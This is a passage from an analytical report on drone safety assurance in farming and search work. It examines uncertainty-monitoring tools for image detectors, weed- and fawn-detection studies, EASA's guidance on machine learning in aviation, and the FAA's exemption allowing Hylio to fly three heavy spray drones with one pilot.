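One common measure of distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If half the training images have a brightness below 120, but 90 per cent of the images taken over a shaded orchard do, the gap at that point is 0.4. The largest gap can range from 0, when the two sets have the same distribution of brightness, to 1, when their brightness values don't overlap.

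According to *Keep your Distance*, earlier research found that a model's accuracy tends to fall as this distance grows. A large distance is therefore a useful warning, but a model can still be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. If the training images contained no snow, SafeML would raise a warning about a person in a dark coat on fresh snow, even though that person may be easy to detect. It would raise no warning about a meadow in June that matches the training images, even if the grass hides a child.

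If the window holds 50 images, a single unusual one can move the curve by at most 2 percentage points. SafeML can therefore detect that a drone has flown into fog or over a different crop, but it may well miss the one frame in which somebody is lying under a tarpaulin.

There is also no agreed way to choose the threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025) calls this a remaining challenge, although researchers have proposed automatic methods. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. This suggests the method is gaining recognition, but an assessor would still need evidence for the threshold used on a particular drone.

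DeepKnowledge instead examines the network's neurons, which are simple units arranged in layers. Each neuron produces a number when an image passes through the network. Before deployment, DeepKnowledge analyses how the neurons behave when the data change and gives a coverage score for how thoroughly the tests have exercised them. In flight, it compares their pattern of activity with what it recorded earlier and estimates how uncertain the detection is.

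This can reveal problems that SafeML would miss, since two images with similar brightness and colour can produce different activity in the network. But DeepKnowledge needs access to the network's internals, which the maker of a commercial farm drone may not give to an operator or assessor. SafeML works with any type of model, though someone still has to supply the training images.

SINADRA is a method for assessing the risk of missing a person. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors connected by probabilities, to combine the uncertainty of the detection with facts about the situation. Suppose the software has a 30 per cent chance of missing someone who is present. Beside a collapsed house, where there is a 20 per cent chance that a person is present, the chance of leaving someone behind is 6 per cent. In an open field, where the chance that a person is present is 0.5 per cent, the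 chance of leaving someone behind is 0.15 per cent. Under SINADRA, the drone would scan the ground by the house again and move on from the field.

The rescan uses battery charge, so this is a sensible way to ration it, but it depends on a good estimate of how likely people are to be in each place. On a farm, the estimate would need to be higher for a footpath at weekends and for an orchard during the harvest.

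### What 99.8 per cent accuracy counts

In the search test, Nikolaou and colleagues set an uncertainty threshold of 90 per cent. When a drone flew high, the three tools' combined output exceeded the threshold, so the drone descended. At the lower height, uncertainty fell to about 75 per cent, and the authors report that accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent. They say this accuracy isn't possible without SESAME's software.

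The uncertainty must be a score on some other scale, much like the 0.9 in the battery trial. If it were the chance that the detector is wrong, 75 per cent uncertainty would mean 25 per cent accuracy. The paper assumes the threshold and doesn't explain how to relate it to people the detector misses.

They also don't define accuracy. It could mean the share of people found, the share of alarms that were real or the share of images that the software classified correctly. Under the last definition, 99.8 per cent accuracy in a search with 10,000 image tiles and 10 people allows 20 wrong tiles. The software could raise 10 false alarms and miss all 10 people.

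The paper does not report the number of people or scenes, the heights, or the accuracy at the higher altitude, so it is unclear how much the descent improved accuracy. If the 99.8 per cent figure is the share of people detected, demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence would require detecting about 1,500 people without a miss, in varied clothing, postures and light.

A fleet that always flew at the lower height should reach the same accuracy without any of the three tools. It would take longer, because halving the height halves the width of each sweep and so doubles the distance to fly. SESAME's advantage is that drones can fly high wherever the view is good and descend only where it isn't. To measure that advantage, the engineers would have had to compare the two fleets on time taken and people missed.

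Descending when the software is uncertain suits a search. A sprayer is already only a few metres above the crop, so if its software is unsure whether a person is below, going lower increases the danger. The sprayer would have to stop, climb or go around.

### Weeds on bare ground in Montana

Farmers who want to spray only the weeds usually map the field with a camera drone first, then send a sprayer to the marked spots. According to Field Advisor's *Five tips to use spray drones effectively*, detecting and spraying in a single flight is less common and uses more battery because the drone has to carry a full tank while it searches.

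Adhikari and Pinto (2026), in *Can high resolution UAV-derived weed maps replace camera based targeted spray application?*, tested the mapping step at a research station in Montana. On three dates in 2025 they flew a drone over a field at 65 feet (20 m), just before a small utility vehicle crossed it with a camera-guided sprayer. They then compared three ways of finding weeds in the drone's pictures with the count from the camera on the vehicle:

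| Method | How it finds weeds | Weeds missed, compared with the ground camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard colour | Picks out green against the ground | 41 to 65% |
| Near-infrared | Sets limits on reflected light that people can't see | 48 to 74% |
| YOLO neural network | Learns from example pictures | 78 to 85% |

The ground camera could pick out weeds between the size of a coin and a golf ball among the crop residue, but the drone often couldn't. Results also got worse over the season, as tall weeds blocked the view of smaller ones in May and June. Adhikari and Pinto call the accuracy in April acceptable, but four weeds in ten went undetected even in the best result of the test.

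The field was also lying fallow, which made the task easier because there was no crop to confuse with the weeds and nearly anything green was a target. That probably helps explain why a simple colour rule beat the neural network. In a growing crop, the rule would mark the crop as well.

The neural network mapped weed patches very well but severely undercounted the plants, possibly because it treated a cluster as a single weed. The undercount is less of a problem for spraying than it looks from the percentages, because a sprayer that covers a whole patch also hits the uncounted plants. The sprayer would still miss isolated small weeds, and Adhikari and Pinto warn that spraying from a drone's map will leave too little herbicide on weeds hidden by stubble or larger plants.

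The study measured the drone's miss rate against a ground camera's detections, not a hand count of the weeds. The true miss rate was higher than measured if the ground camera also overlooked some weeds, and lower if it reported weeds that weren't there.

Commercial figures can look very different. Iowa State University Extension's *Drone-based Weed Mapping for Targeted Spraying* cites 94 per cent detection accuracy over 13,000 acres (5,300 hectares) in 2024, a figure the mapping company Sentera gave for its own product. The two results may not conflict, since software can have high accuracy by area of ground while missing many individual plants. A farmer comparing products would need to know whether each figure measures areas or plants, and who measured it.

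The number of weeds in the test matters as well. *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (2025) reports that a ground robot found 26 of the 27 weeds in its test images, or 96.3 per cent. With so few weeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 81 to 99.9 per cent, and one more miss would have lowered the measured rate to under 93 per cent. The robot also raised three false alarms, so about one in ten of its detections would have wasted herbicide.

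### Weeds that look like rice

Weeds are harder to detect when a crop is growing. GROW's *How Drones Could Target Late-Season Weed Escapes in Rice* describes a Texas trial in which barnyardgrass was difficult to find because it has evolved to resemble rice until its seed heads appear. The software, which relied on plant height and reflected red light, found over 90 per cent of hemp sesbania, a weed that grew to about 2 m. It found 63 per cent of barnyardgrass in 2021 and 59 per cent in 2022. It missed weeds that were no taller than the rice.

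The trial separated recognition errors from spraying errors. On some plots the drone sprayed positions that people had marked on foot, and on others it sprayed positions from the software. In 2022, control of barnyardgrass averaged 83 per cent with the hand-marked positions and 68 per cent with the software's, where 100 per cent means that every plant died. Since the drone and the herbicide were the same, most of the 15-point difference probably came from weeds that the software missed or located slightly wrong.

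Placement matters because the drone sprayed a spot only about 60 cm wide. The software put the centre of a barnyardgrass patch 23 to 25 cm from its true position on average, which leaves little room for a gust of wind. A wider spot would tolerate larger errors, but it would also put more herbicide on the rice. (What happens when herbicide leaves the field altogether is the subject of the section on spray drift.)

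Whether weed-detection errors are acceptable is largely an economic question. Spot spraying used 41 to 45 per cent less herbicide than treating the whole plot, and the farmer can send the drone back to spray surviving weeds. A second flight cannot correct the error when a mower kills an animal that the drone missed.

### Fawns in long grass

Roe deer fawns lie still when danger approaches, so mowers kill many of them. In *Thermal-UAV assisted detection and relocation of roe deer fawns in managed grasslands*, Kjellander, van der Heide and colleagues tested whether a drone with a thermal camera could find them first. They marked 40 fawns, mostly with radio collars, days or weeks before mowing. A pilot who didn't know where the fawns were then searched the fields early in the morning. The pilot found 22 of the 24 radio-marked fawns in fields due for mowing. The team moved every fawn it found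 to safety, less than 300 m away, and all of them survived for at least four days.

This is stronger evidence than SESAME's accuracy figure because the researchers knew how many fawns were there and could count the misses. Most surveys can count only the animals they find. The sample is still small, so the 95 per cent range for the detection rate is wide, from 73 to 99 per cent. The result also comes from a human pilot using a thermal camera, and software finding fawns unaided might do better or worse.

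Flight height sets a hard limit on thermal searches for fawns. The drone in *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer* had a thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels. At 40 m each pixel covers 5.75 cm of ground, so a fawn 20 cm across fills about 3.5 by 3.5 pixels, just above the recommended minimum of 3 by 3. At 46 m the fawn would just meet that minimum. If a drone flying at 40 m kept a constant altitude while the ground dropped by 10 m, the fawn would fill only 2.8 by 2.8 pixels.

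Flying lower gives more pixels per square metre of ground but takes longer. At 40 m and 5 m/s, the camera covers about a hectare a minute, and at 20 m it covers half that. The researchers flew without overlap between images, which saves time but means that most of the ground is photographed only once.

Vegetation can block even a good thermal camera's view. In *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, researchers in South Korea struggled to tell animals apart among flattened reeds and in shade. Some targets they first took for animals turned out to be waste or other species. When the camera detected a warm object, the pilot could interrupt the automatic route and fly the drone closer to identify it. This resembles SESAME's descent, except that a person decided whether to fly closer and confirmed what was there.

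A thermal camera detects differences in surface temperature, so a warm animal stands out against cool grass at dawn. By midday the sun may have warmed bare soil and stones to the animal's temperature, and the drone then misses some animals and mistakes some stones for animals. A detection rate measured early on a May morning is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a hot July afternoon.

A farmer could also use such a search to protect animals from a spraying fleet. A camera drone would search the field at dawn, someone would check the alarms, and the crew would move the fawns or mark no-spray areas. The sprayer would not keep stopping for false alarms, because a person would have removed them before the work began. However, the result goes out of date, because although fawns mostly stay where they are, a dog or a walker can enter the field ten minutes after the search.

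### Stopping for a person

A sprayer that has to detect that walker on its own has little time. The Kokonoe drone, spraying at 4.2 m/s, would have needed more than 8 m to stop short of an obstacle if its pilot took one second to react. If software recognised a person and sent the command in half a second, the drone would still need at least 6 m. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 10 m/s the total is about 23 m.

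At that distance, a sprayer's forward-facing camera shows a person from the side, perhaps half hidden by a vine. Images from a search drone mostly show heads and shoulders from above. Most of a sprayer's images would therefore be unfamiliar to a network trained on search images, and its results in a search would be a poor predictor of how well it detects people from a sprayer.

A drone can stop for a person without identifying them as one if its obstacle radar halts it for anything solid in its path, whether a walker or a post. That removes one source of error, but someone crouching among the plants may return much the same signal as the crop, and a radar sensitive enough to detect them could stop the drone at every tall stalk.

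Engineers would need about 300 trial approaches without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone's detection system misses fewer than 1 in 100 people. The trials would have to include people kneeling, carrying ladders and wearing green, but engineers could use dummies for most of them. A change of crop or camera could invalidate the result.

### What European regulators ask of machine learning

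For ordinary flight software, an assessor can trace each function back to a written requirement. With a trained network there is no line of code that defines what a person looks like, so the evidence has to cover the data as well. EASA (2026) sets out the questions it wants authorities to ask in a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Among other things, an applicant should be able to explain:

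- what the system is for, where it may operate and what nobody should use it for
- how the developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represent real conditions
- how the system performs in normal, abnormal and extreme cases
- what the human role is, and whether it is realistic
- how the operator will notice after deployment that performance has fallen or that the incoming data have changed

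A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. For the Montana colour method, this might be fallow ground in April, seen from 20 m, with weeds above a certain size. Results from June or from a wheat field would fall outside it. SafeML could help to answer the question about changing data. Readers can't answer most of the other questions from the published account of the SESAME search test, because it doesn't describe the people, the scenes or the heights.

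EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree to which people rely on the system. It distinguishes four levels of AI, for which the farm examples here are illustrative:

| Level | EASA's description, in short | Possible farm example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old survey photographs |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | A weed map that a farmer checks before spraying |
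| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | A sprayer that stops for people while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | A fleet that chooses its targets with nobody supervising |

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary from a website on drone rules, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Developers would grade each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect on safety, and the grade would help determine how much assurance the system needs.

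EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI in June and took comments until 12 August. The paper, which isn't law, extends the guidance to Level 3. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog that summarises the paper's opening chapters, Level 3 includes both systems that a person supervises from a distance and systems with no human involvement.

Farm drones could come under these rules, but neither document binds their operators yet. Article 108 of the AI Act amends Europe's basic aviation law, including its articles on unmanned aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA invited comments from the unmanned sector. EASA's proposal is a general framework. According to 120magl, a second proposal planned for 2026 will adapt it to the existing rules for airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic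 management, but EASA's September paper doesn't mention one. In May 2026 the European Commission also agreed in principle to defer the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists spotting obstacles on delivery pads, avoiding other aircraft and managing drone traffic as uses of AI in drones, but no farm uses, so farming doesn't seem to be a priority. For now, an operator who relies on person detection to keep people safe would have to justify doing so when applying for permission to fly.

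An aviation authority's interest in detection software would probably depend more on the software's purpose than on its technology. If a weed detector only opens and closes a nozzle, its errors don't affect the flight, and the authority has little reason to examine it. If the same detector also steers the drone from weed to weed, a false positive beside a power line is a flight safety problem. A detector that stops the drone for people is itself a safety function.

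EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A farmer who checks only the marked patches on a weed map hasn't fully verified it, because this catches false positives but not the weeds that the software missed. To check for missed weeds, someone also has to inspect a sample of the unmarked ground.

The same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Having a pilot confirm each alarm is a realistic safeguard if there are only a few alarms an hour and most are real. If three drones each covered 10,000 tiles with the error rates in the meadow example, one pilot would receive about 330 alarms, 300 of them false.

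## One pilot, three heavy spray drones: the FAA's Hylio exemption

On 26 February 2024 the FAA allowed Hylio, a drone manufacturer in Richmond, Texas, to fly three heavy spray drones at once with one pilot, by day or night and without a visual observer. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption*, No. 22003, contains Hylio's arguments, the agency's replies and 46 conditions. By May 2024 the FAA had made these terms standard for heavy spray drones, according to Rupprecht Law's *FAA Drone Spraying Exemption*, a guide by a US aviation lawyer.

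### Rules written for a pilot on board

US law divides drones at 55 pounds (25 kg), counting whatever they carry. Lighter ones fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA wrote for small drones. Heavier ones come under Part 91, the general rules of flight, which assume a pilot on board. Spraying also brings in Part 137, the rules for agricultural aircraft. Hylio's AG-230, an eight-rotor drone, weighs up to 165 pounds (75 kg) with its load, so Hylio had to follow rules like these or get excused from them:

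| Rule | Why it doesn't fit | What Hylio offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt and shoulder harness | Nobody is on board | Nothing |
| Certificate of airworthiness | The FAA issues none for this drone | Checks before each flight, scheduled maintenance |
| Pilot's certificate for crewed aircraft | The pilot never leaves the ground | Remote pilot certificate, plus training in spraying |
| 500 feet (152 m) from people, vehicles and buildings | Some crops grow closer to buildings than that | Low, slow flight within the pilot's sight |
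| Altimeter set to local air pressure | The drone needs its height above the crop | Radar that measures height above the ground |
| Fuel for 20 minutes beyond the planned landing | Most flights are shorter than 20 minutes | A smaller energy reserve |

An exemption lifts only the rules it lists, as Rupprecht Law points out, and the operator must still obey all the others. An applicant must explain why the exemption "would not adversely affect safety" or how the applicant would keep safety "at least equal" to what the rule provides, according to FAA's *Dispensing Chemicals and Agricultural Products (Part 137) with UAS*. The second test, known as the "equivalent level of safety", has no numerical threshold, unlike the JARUS benchmark of one death per million flight hours. The applicant identifies the harm the rule prevents and shows that something else prevents it at least as well.

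The fuel rule, for example, requires 20 minutes of fuel so that a helicopter pilot who can't land at the planned place has time to reach another. A drone flying 10 feet above a bean field can land in the field, and Hylio argued that the worst likely result is damage to a few plants.

The test works less well for the most unusual part of the request, because no rule in Part 91 deals with one pilot flying several aircraft. Part 91 was written for a pilot sitting in one cockpit. The FAA noted that Hylio had therefore not asked for relief from any particular regulation on this point. The agency instead examined Hylio's own risk analysis and judged that it dealt adequately with the hazards.

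The agency also compared the drones with crop-dusting planes, which can weigh thousands of pounds and carry flammable fuel, and concluded that one or even three AG-230s present less hazard. That is surely right for a single crash, but a drone covers less ground in an hour than a plane, so it must fly longer to treat the same field, and a farmer who would otherwise have used a tractor is adding an aircraft. A 75 kg drone at its permitted speed of 30 mph (13.4 m/s) has about 6,700 joules of kinetic energy, some 23 times EASA's upper limit for a non-lethal impact.

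### Hylio's safeguards

Hylio's full petition was for three drones under one operator, although the public summary, FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023), mentions only "multiple" drones. Hylio's chief executive, Arthur Erickson, told Agri-Pulse in *FAA exemption opens up possibilities for agricultural drone swarming* that the rules until then required a pilot and a spotter for each heavy drone. Three drones therefore needed six people.

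In place of the other five, Hylio offered these safeguards:

- The drones spray at an average of about 10 feet (3 m), fly slower than 30 mph and never go above 200 feet (61 m).
- Each has duplicate navigation systems and flight computers, and five radars that look forwards, backwards, left, right and up for obstacles.
- A geofence keeps each drone inside the treatment area. It uses the radar altimeter for height, with air pressure and satellite positioning as a backup.
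- If the pilot calls all three back, they climb to 20, 30 and 40 feet so that their routes home don't cross at the same height.
- One laptop commands the whole fleet by radio, and each drone also has its own handheld controller, which shows the view from its camera.
- At night, each drone carries lights in the colour that marks it on the laptop screen.

The return heights keep the drones apart only if the height readings are accurate. Uncorrected satellite positioning can be off by several metres vertically, so if a drone lost its radar altimeter, the error could take up most of the 10-foot gap. Rural power lines commonly hang between 20 and 40 feet, so a drone that has been spraying safely underneath one may climb into it when it returns. The pilot would have to choose the return heights for each field, or put the landing spots on the same side of the wires as the crop.

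On battery reserves, Hylio cited earlier exemptions that had replaced the 20-minute reserve with five minutes or the manufacturer's recommendation. Its flights in Central America averaged 12 minutes, so a 20-minute reserve would have required a 32-minute battery and left almost two-thirds of the charge unused. With a five-minute reserve, 29 per cent is unused.

The FAA did not adopt the five-minute figure. Under condition 39, the pilot may not take off unless every drone has enough power, given the wind and weather, to finish the job and still land in a known area without undue risk. If the manufacturer recommends a particular reserve, the pilot must keep to it, as long as it is enough for a safe landing. Hylio makes the AG-230, so when it flies that drone it follows its own recommendation. A flexible requirement is sensible for drones that differ in size and load, but it is harder for an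 inspector to enforce than a fixed number.

### What the FAA granted and changed

The FAA gave relief from every regulation on Hylio's list and added three that Hylio had not asked about. It refused nothing outright, but it altered several of the terms:

| Hylio's proposal | The FAA's decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot for three drones | Granted, if the flights are automated, the autopilots keep the drones apart and each drone has a backup remote control | 9–11 |
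| No visual observer | Granted, if the pilot keeps the drones in sight and stays at the ground station while any of them is flying | 8, 12, 13, 26 |
| Night flights | Granted, with extra training and lights, and either a lit field or an inspection in daylight | 16, 22, 30–32 |
| No need to ask owners before flying within 500 feet of their vehicles or buildings | Granted down to 100 feet (30 m); closer than that, Hylio needs permission | 43 |
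| A five-minute reserve or the manufacturer's figure | Replaced by "sufficient reserve" | 39 |
| Pilots with a second-class medical certificate | Relaxed to third-class | 23 |
| Use of the AG-230 | Widened to any drone on the FAA's list of approved farm models | 4 |

The last change makes Hylio's evidence less relevant to what the exemption permits. The company's flight record, manuals and radar all concern its own drone, but Condition 4 also lets Hylio fly other companies' models, provided that the ground station suits them and a failure in one drone can't disturb the others.

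The FAA had earlier let another company, DroneSeed, fly five drones per pilot. In a footnote, the FAA describes Hylio's limit of three as a reduction from that ratio to make up for flying at night and without an observer. But Hylio had requested only three drones per pilot, so the FAA did not cut the number it asked for.

In another footnote, the FAA corrects Hylio's description of the AG-230 as "fully autonomous", because the system requires human involvement. Yet the agency relied heavily on automation when it allowed one pilot to oversee three drones without an observer. It reasoned that the pilot's workload would be minimal because the drones largely fly themselves, and that the pilot would take manual control only in an abnormal event.

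The FAA excused Hylio from using a visual observer but enclosed a document that requires one, which may have been an oversight. The document is a standard certificate from the agency's air traffic branch, known as a COA, which every flight must follow. It dates from November 2019 and requires a visual observer "at all times". Under condition 7 of the exemption, the stricter provision applies if the two documents conflict, and Hylio must apply for a new COA if the enclosed one doesn't allow what it wants to do. Read literally, the documents still required Hylio to use an observer when the exemption was granted. The agency plainly didn't intend this, but a company defending itself after an accident would not want to rely on the agency's intent.

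### The final terms

Condition 43 requires the drones to stay at least 500 feet from anyone who is not taking part. To spray all of a square 40-acre (16-hectare) field without interruption, the pilot needs about 119 acres clear of other people, which is about three times the area of the crop and probably includes much of the neighbours' land. The drones may fly closer to people behind something that would protect them, such as a wall, but must stop if one of them steps out.

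The terms are looser near vehicles and buildings. Between 100 and 500 feet from them, the drones must stay inside an active geofence and fly no faster than 15 mph and no higher than 20 feet. To fly them this close, the pilot needs at least 25 hours' experience of spraying by drone and seven hours on that model. Halving the speed from 30 mph cuts the impact energy to a quarter, which is still almost six times the non-lethal limit.

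The exemption sets no minimum distance for the crew, and the drones may fly over them. It protects the pilot better than it protects helpers. A pilot without an observer may not leave the ground station to load or service a drone until all three are on the ground. That rule would have barred the pilot at Depew, whose hand was injured by a rotor, from going to pick up batteries during a take-off. Helpers may still do this, and the FAA encourages operators to use them so that the pilot isn't distracted.

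Operators also have a commercial reason to hire a helper. Suppose each drone flies for 12 minutes and takes three minutes to service. A pilot working alone lands all three, spends nine minutes servicing them and starts again, which keeps an average of 1.7 drones in the air. If a helper is beside each drone as it lands and services it while the other two fly, the average rises to 2.4, which allows 40 per cent more spraying.

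Pilots need a remote pilot certificate and must complete Hylio's own training, which has to cover flying at night, flying multiple drones and flying without an observer, separately and together. They also take the Part 137 knowledge and skill tests. The knowledge test covers pesticide handling and effects. For multi-rotor drones, the skill test keeps only one flying manoeuvre from the crewed test, the swath run, which is a straight pass over the crop. The company's chief supervisor may take these tests without an FAA examiner, as long as the company keeps a signed record.

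Hylio must follow the manufacturer's maintenance instructions, inspect each drone before every flight and record all repairs. After replacing a critical part, it must make a test flight at least 500 feet from other people. Rupprecht Law warns operators that a software update also counts as an alteration. It cites one manufacturer's update that accidentally disabled the function that shuts off the sprayer when a drone loses its radio link, so the drone sprayed all the way home.

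Hylio has 24 hours to report any accident, incident or flight outside the planned boundary. The COA also requires a monthly report of each drone's flights, hours, equipment malfunctions and lost radio links, and an operator that hasn't flown must report zero.

### What 3,000 flight hours can prove

Hylio's main evidence was its record in El Salvador, Honduras and Guatemala. Between 2018 and 2020 the AG-230 made 15,000 flights there, totaling 3,000 hours, and sprayed more than 50,000 acres (20,000 hectares). Many of the flights were at night and out of the pilot's sight.

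Suppose that there was no serious failure in all that time. That would not mean that the failure rate was zero, because a drone with a modest failure rate can also be lucky for 3,000 hours. If the true rate is r failures per hour, the chance of a clean record is e^(−3,000r). At one failure per 1,000 hours this is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely than that, so one per 1,000 hours is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians shorten the calculation to the rule of three:

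**upper limit = 3 / hours flown without a failure**

The same rule gives an upper limit of one failure per 5,000 flights. The rule applies only if there were no failures, and the FAA does not state whether Hylio had any. Its published analysis gives no count of crashes, motor failures or lost links. Hylio submitted a "Use Case History" that may include these counts, but the company marked its supporting documents as proprietary. A single serious failure would raise the upper limit to 1.6 failures per 1,000 hours, and five would raise it to 3.5.

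How much this matters depends on who is at risk. The farmland example in the first section used the same rate, one failure per 1,000 hours, and the risk from a drone up to 3 m across was below the JARUS limit by a factor of three. The 500-foot rule should lower the risk further. A clean record of 3,000 hours would therefore be reasonable evidence that bystanders are adequately protected from a single falling drone.

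It would be much weaker evidence about the fleet. These flights were the basis for Hylio's multi-drone procedures, but the FAA does not report how many of the flight hours came from three drones flying at once. If all of them did, the fleet as a whole flew for only 1,000 hours, and the upper limit on the rate of faults that disable every drone at once would be one per 333 hours.

Hylio also gained much of its experience under different conditions, with the drones beyond the pilot's sight, whereas the exemption requires the pilot to see them throughout. The AG-230 in the petition had an "upgraded" obstacle system, so some of the earlier flights may have used an older one. In the argument about fuel, Hylio calls its drone a hexacopter, which has six rotors, but the AG-230 has eight, so somebody may have copied the passage from another petition.

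Hylio could not practically show through test flying alone that its drones meet the target used in crewed aviation, one hazardous failure per 10 million hours. It would need 30 million hours without such a failure. All US spray drones together would take between 37 and 111 years to fly that many hours at the 2025 rate estimated earlier, 270,000 to 820,000 hours a year. Regulators therefore have to rely on design, procedures and limits on where the drones fly. The FAA lists seven documents that it relied on for the exemption, and their descriptions suggest that all are plans or manuals. These explain how Hylio intends to operate, but they are not evidence that the drones and pilots perform as intended.

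### The crop-dusters' objection

Only two organisations commented on the petition. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, supported it in full. NAAA, the crop-dusting association, accepted night flights with strobe lights and flights within 500 feet of buildings, but no closer than 100 feet. It opposed flying without an observer and asked how the drones would detect a crewed plane, since Hylio had not described a comprehensive system for this. It also complained that it could not judge the safeguards because it wasn't allowed to read them.

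The FAA answered that the law requires it to protect proprietary information. It cited the five radars for detection, which according to Hylio work better on moving objects than on stationary ones. The agency also relied on the drones' low flying height, the pilot's duty to watch the sky, and the notice to other pilots that Hylio must request between 24 and 72 hours before each operation. It had also searched its accident data and found no collisions or near-collisions between farm drones and other aircraft.

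That search result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The FAA gives no flight hours, so the rule of three can't turn the result into a rate. A near miss also enters the data only if someone reports it and can tell the drone was a sprayer. NAAA's own survey of unsafe encounters has the same problem, because a pilot flying past at speed can seldom tell whose drone it was.

A better argument is that the drones fly low. A drone descending at 3 m/s from 10 feet lands in about a second. A plane at 60 m/s takes just over three seconds to cover 200 m, so even a late warning could be enough. From the 40-foot return height, the descent takes about four seconds, so the warning has to come when the plane is more than 240 m away. The radar's range isn't public.

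After the decision, NAAA argued in *Precedent-Setting Part 137 UAS Exemption Granted to Hylio* (2024) that the obstacle avoidance system isn't a reliable safeguard, because the user may turn it off when a mission seems safe enough without it. The FAA had not answered this point. None of the exemption's 46 conditions requires obstacle avoidance to be on, or even fitted, though Condition 14 makes Hylio's own manuals binding, and they may require it. The FAA accepted the radar as an answer to the earlier objection, but unless the manuals require its use, the pilot decides whether to use it.

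NAAA also doubted that one person could prevent harm from spraying while in charge of three drones, possibly in the dark. The FAA cited the knowledge and skill tests and state pesticide licences. These tests and licences show that a pilot understands pesticides and can fly a straight pass, but they don't measure how well the pilot divides attention among three drones.

Condition 41 requires the drones to give way to all crewed aircraft. The FAA has proposed a rule to replace many such exemptions, and who should give way under that rule is disputed (see the next section).

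### When two drones need help at once

The FAA's analysis cites no experiment on how many drones one person can supervise. Researchers who study human control of robots have a simple estimate called fan-out:

**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time is how long it needs attention each time. If a sprayer runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of the pilot's time, the fan-out, or number of sprayers one pilot can handle, is 11. Three drones are therefore probably easy to manage on an ordinary day. But fan-out is an average that assumes robots can wait their turn, and a drone in trouble often can't wait.

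Suppose instead that each drone has a problem once every two hours and that the pilot takes two minutes to resolve each one. A fleet of three drones then has a problem every 40 minutes. The chance that one of the other two drones also has a problem during those two minutes is about 3 per cent, so two drones will need help at the same time about once every 20 hours of fleet flying, which might be several times in a busy month. With five drones it would happen every six hours, because there are ten possible pairs instead of three. On these assumptions, a limit of three drones rather than five prevents 70 per cent of the overlaps.

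The calculation treats problems as independent, but some of them aren't. The FAA lists four abnormal events in which the pilot would take manual control: motor failure, loss of satellite signal, loss of programming data and a breach of the geofence. Motors usually fail one at a time, but the whole field can lose satellite signal at once, and condition 34 then requires the pilot to recover or land the drones immediately. Each of the three drones has its own handheld controller, so the pilot could not fly them all manually at the same time.

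If landing one drone by hand takes 20 seconds, the third drone has to wait 40 seconds. Drifting at 4 m/s in a light wind, it would travel 160 m in that time, more than the 500 feet (152 m) that is supposed to separate it from other people. A single laptop command that lands all three would avoid the wait, as long as the drones can descend safely without satellite positioning. Hylio gave the FAA procedures for handling several drones in an emergency, but they are in the proprietary manuals. Condition 35 forbids a failure in one drone from affecting the others, but it doesn't cover a failure with an outside cause that affects all of them.

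An assessor could test this cheaply, because Hylio's ground station software includes a simulator for practising spray missions. The company could simulate all three drones losing their satellite signal at an unexpected moment and measure how long pilots take to land them. Testing twenty pilots would give a far better idea of a safe ratio than the present choice between three and five drones per pilot.

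Flying without an observer adds to the pilot's workload. The *A46 Final Report* from ASSURE, a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA, divides an observer's work into detecting crewed aircraft and avoiding them. Without an observer, the pilot has to do both while keeping three drones in view, and an emergency with one drone takes the pilot's eyes off the sky and the other two.

The FAA accepted that darkness makes this harder. It allows the pilot to work in an unlit field after inspecting it by day. A daytime inspection is a good way to find ditches and wires, but it will not reveal someone who walks in after sunset.

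### From one company to standard terms

Exemption 22003 applied only to Hylio and was due to end on 31 March 2026 unless the FAA extended or replaced it. Other operators could get the same terms quickly by petitioning for a summary grant, the FAA's term for an exemption based on one it has already granted. Rupprecht Law reports that a new kind of request can take 12 to 18 months, though Hylio's took just over six.

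In November 2024 the FAA granted the first exemption for limited spraying beyond the pilot's sight. By June 2026 this was part of the standard terms, which Rupprecht Law reproduces:

| | Hylio, February 2024 | Standard terms, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per pilot | 3 | 3 |
| Top speed | 30 mph, or the manufacturer's limit if lower | The manufacturer's limit |
| Flying out of the pilot's sight | Not allowed | Allowed with a visual observer where land or tall plants block the view |
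| Medical certificate | Always | Only at night or for manual flying |
| Backup control | A remote control for each drone | A system that can operate each drone independently |
| If the radio link fails | Follow a set route, or land | Stop spraying, then do the same |
| Obstacles | Examine the area | Examine it and program the obstacles into the software |

Hylio had been allowed to fly without an observer, but out-of-sight flights require one. The observer must be able to watch the sky for two miles around the drone, or keep the area secure, and may have no other task. The drones must fly automatically, and the pilot needs a working receiver for ADS-B, the radio signal that many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position.

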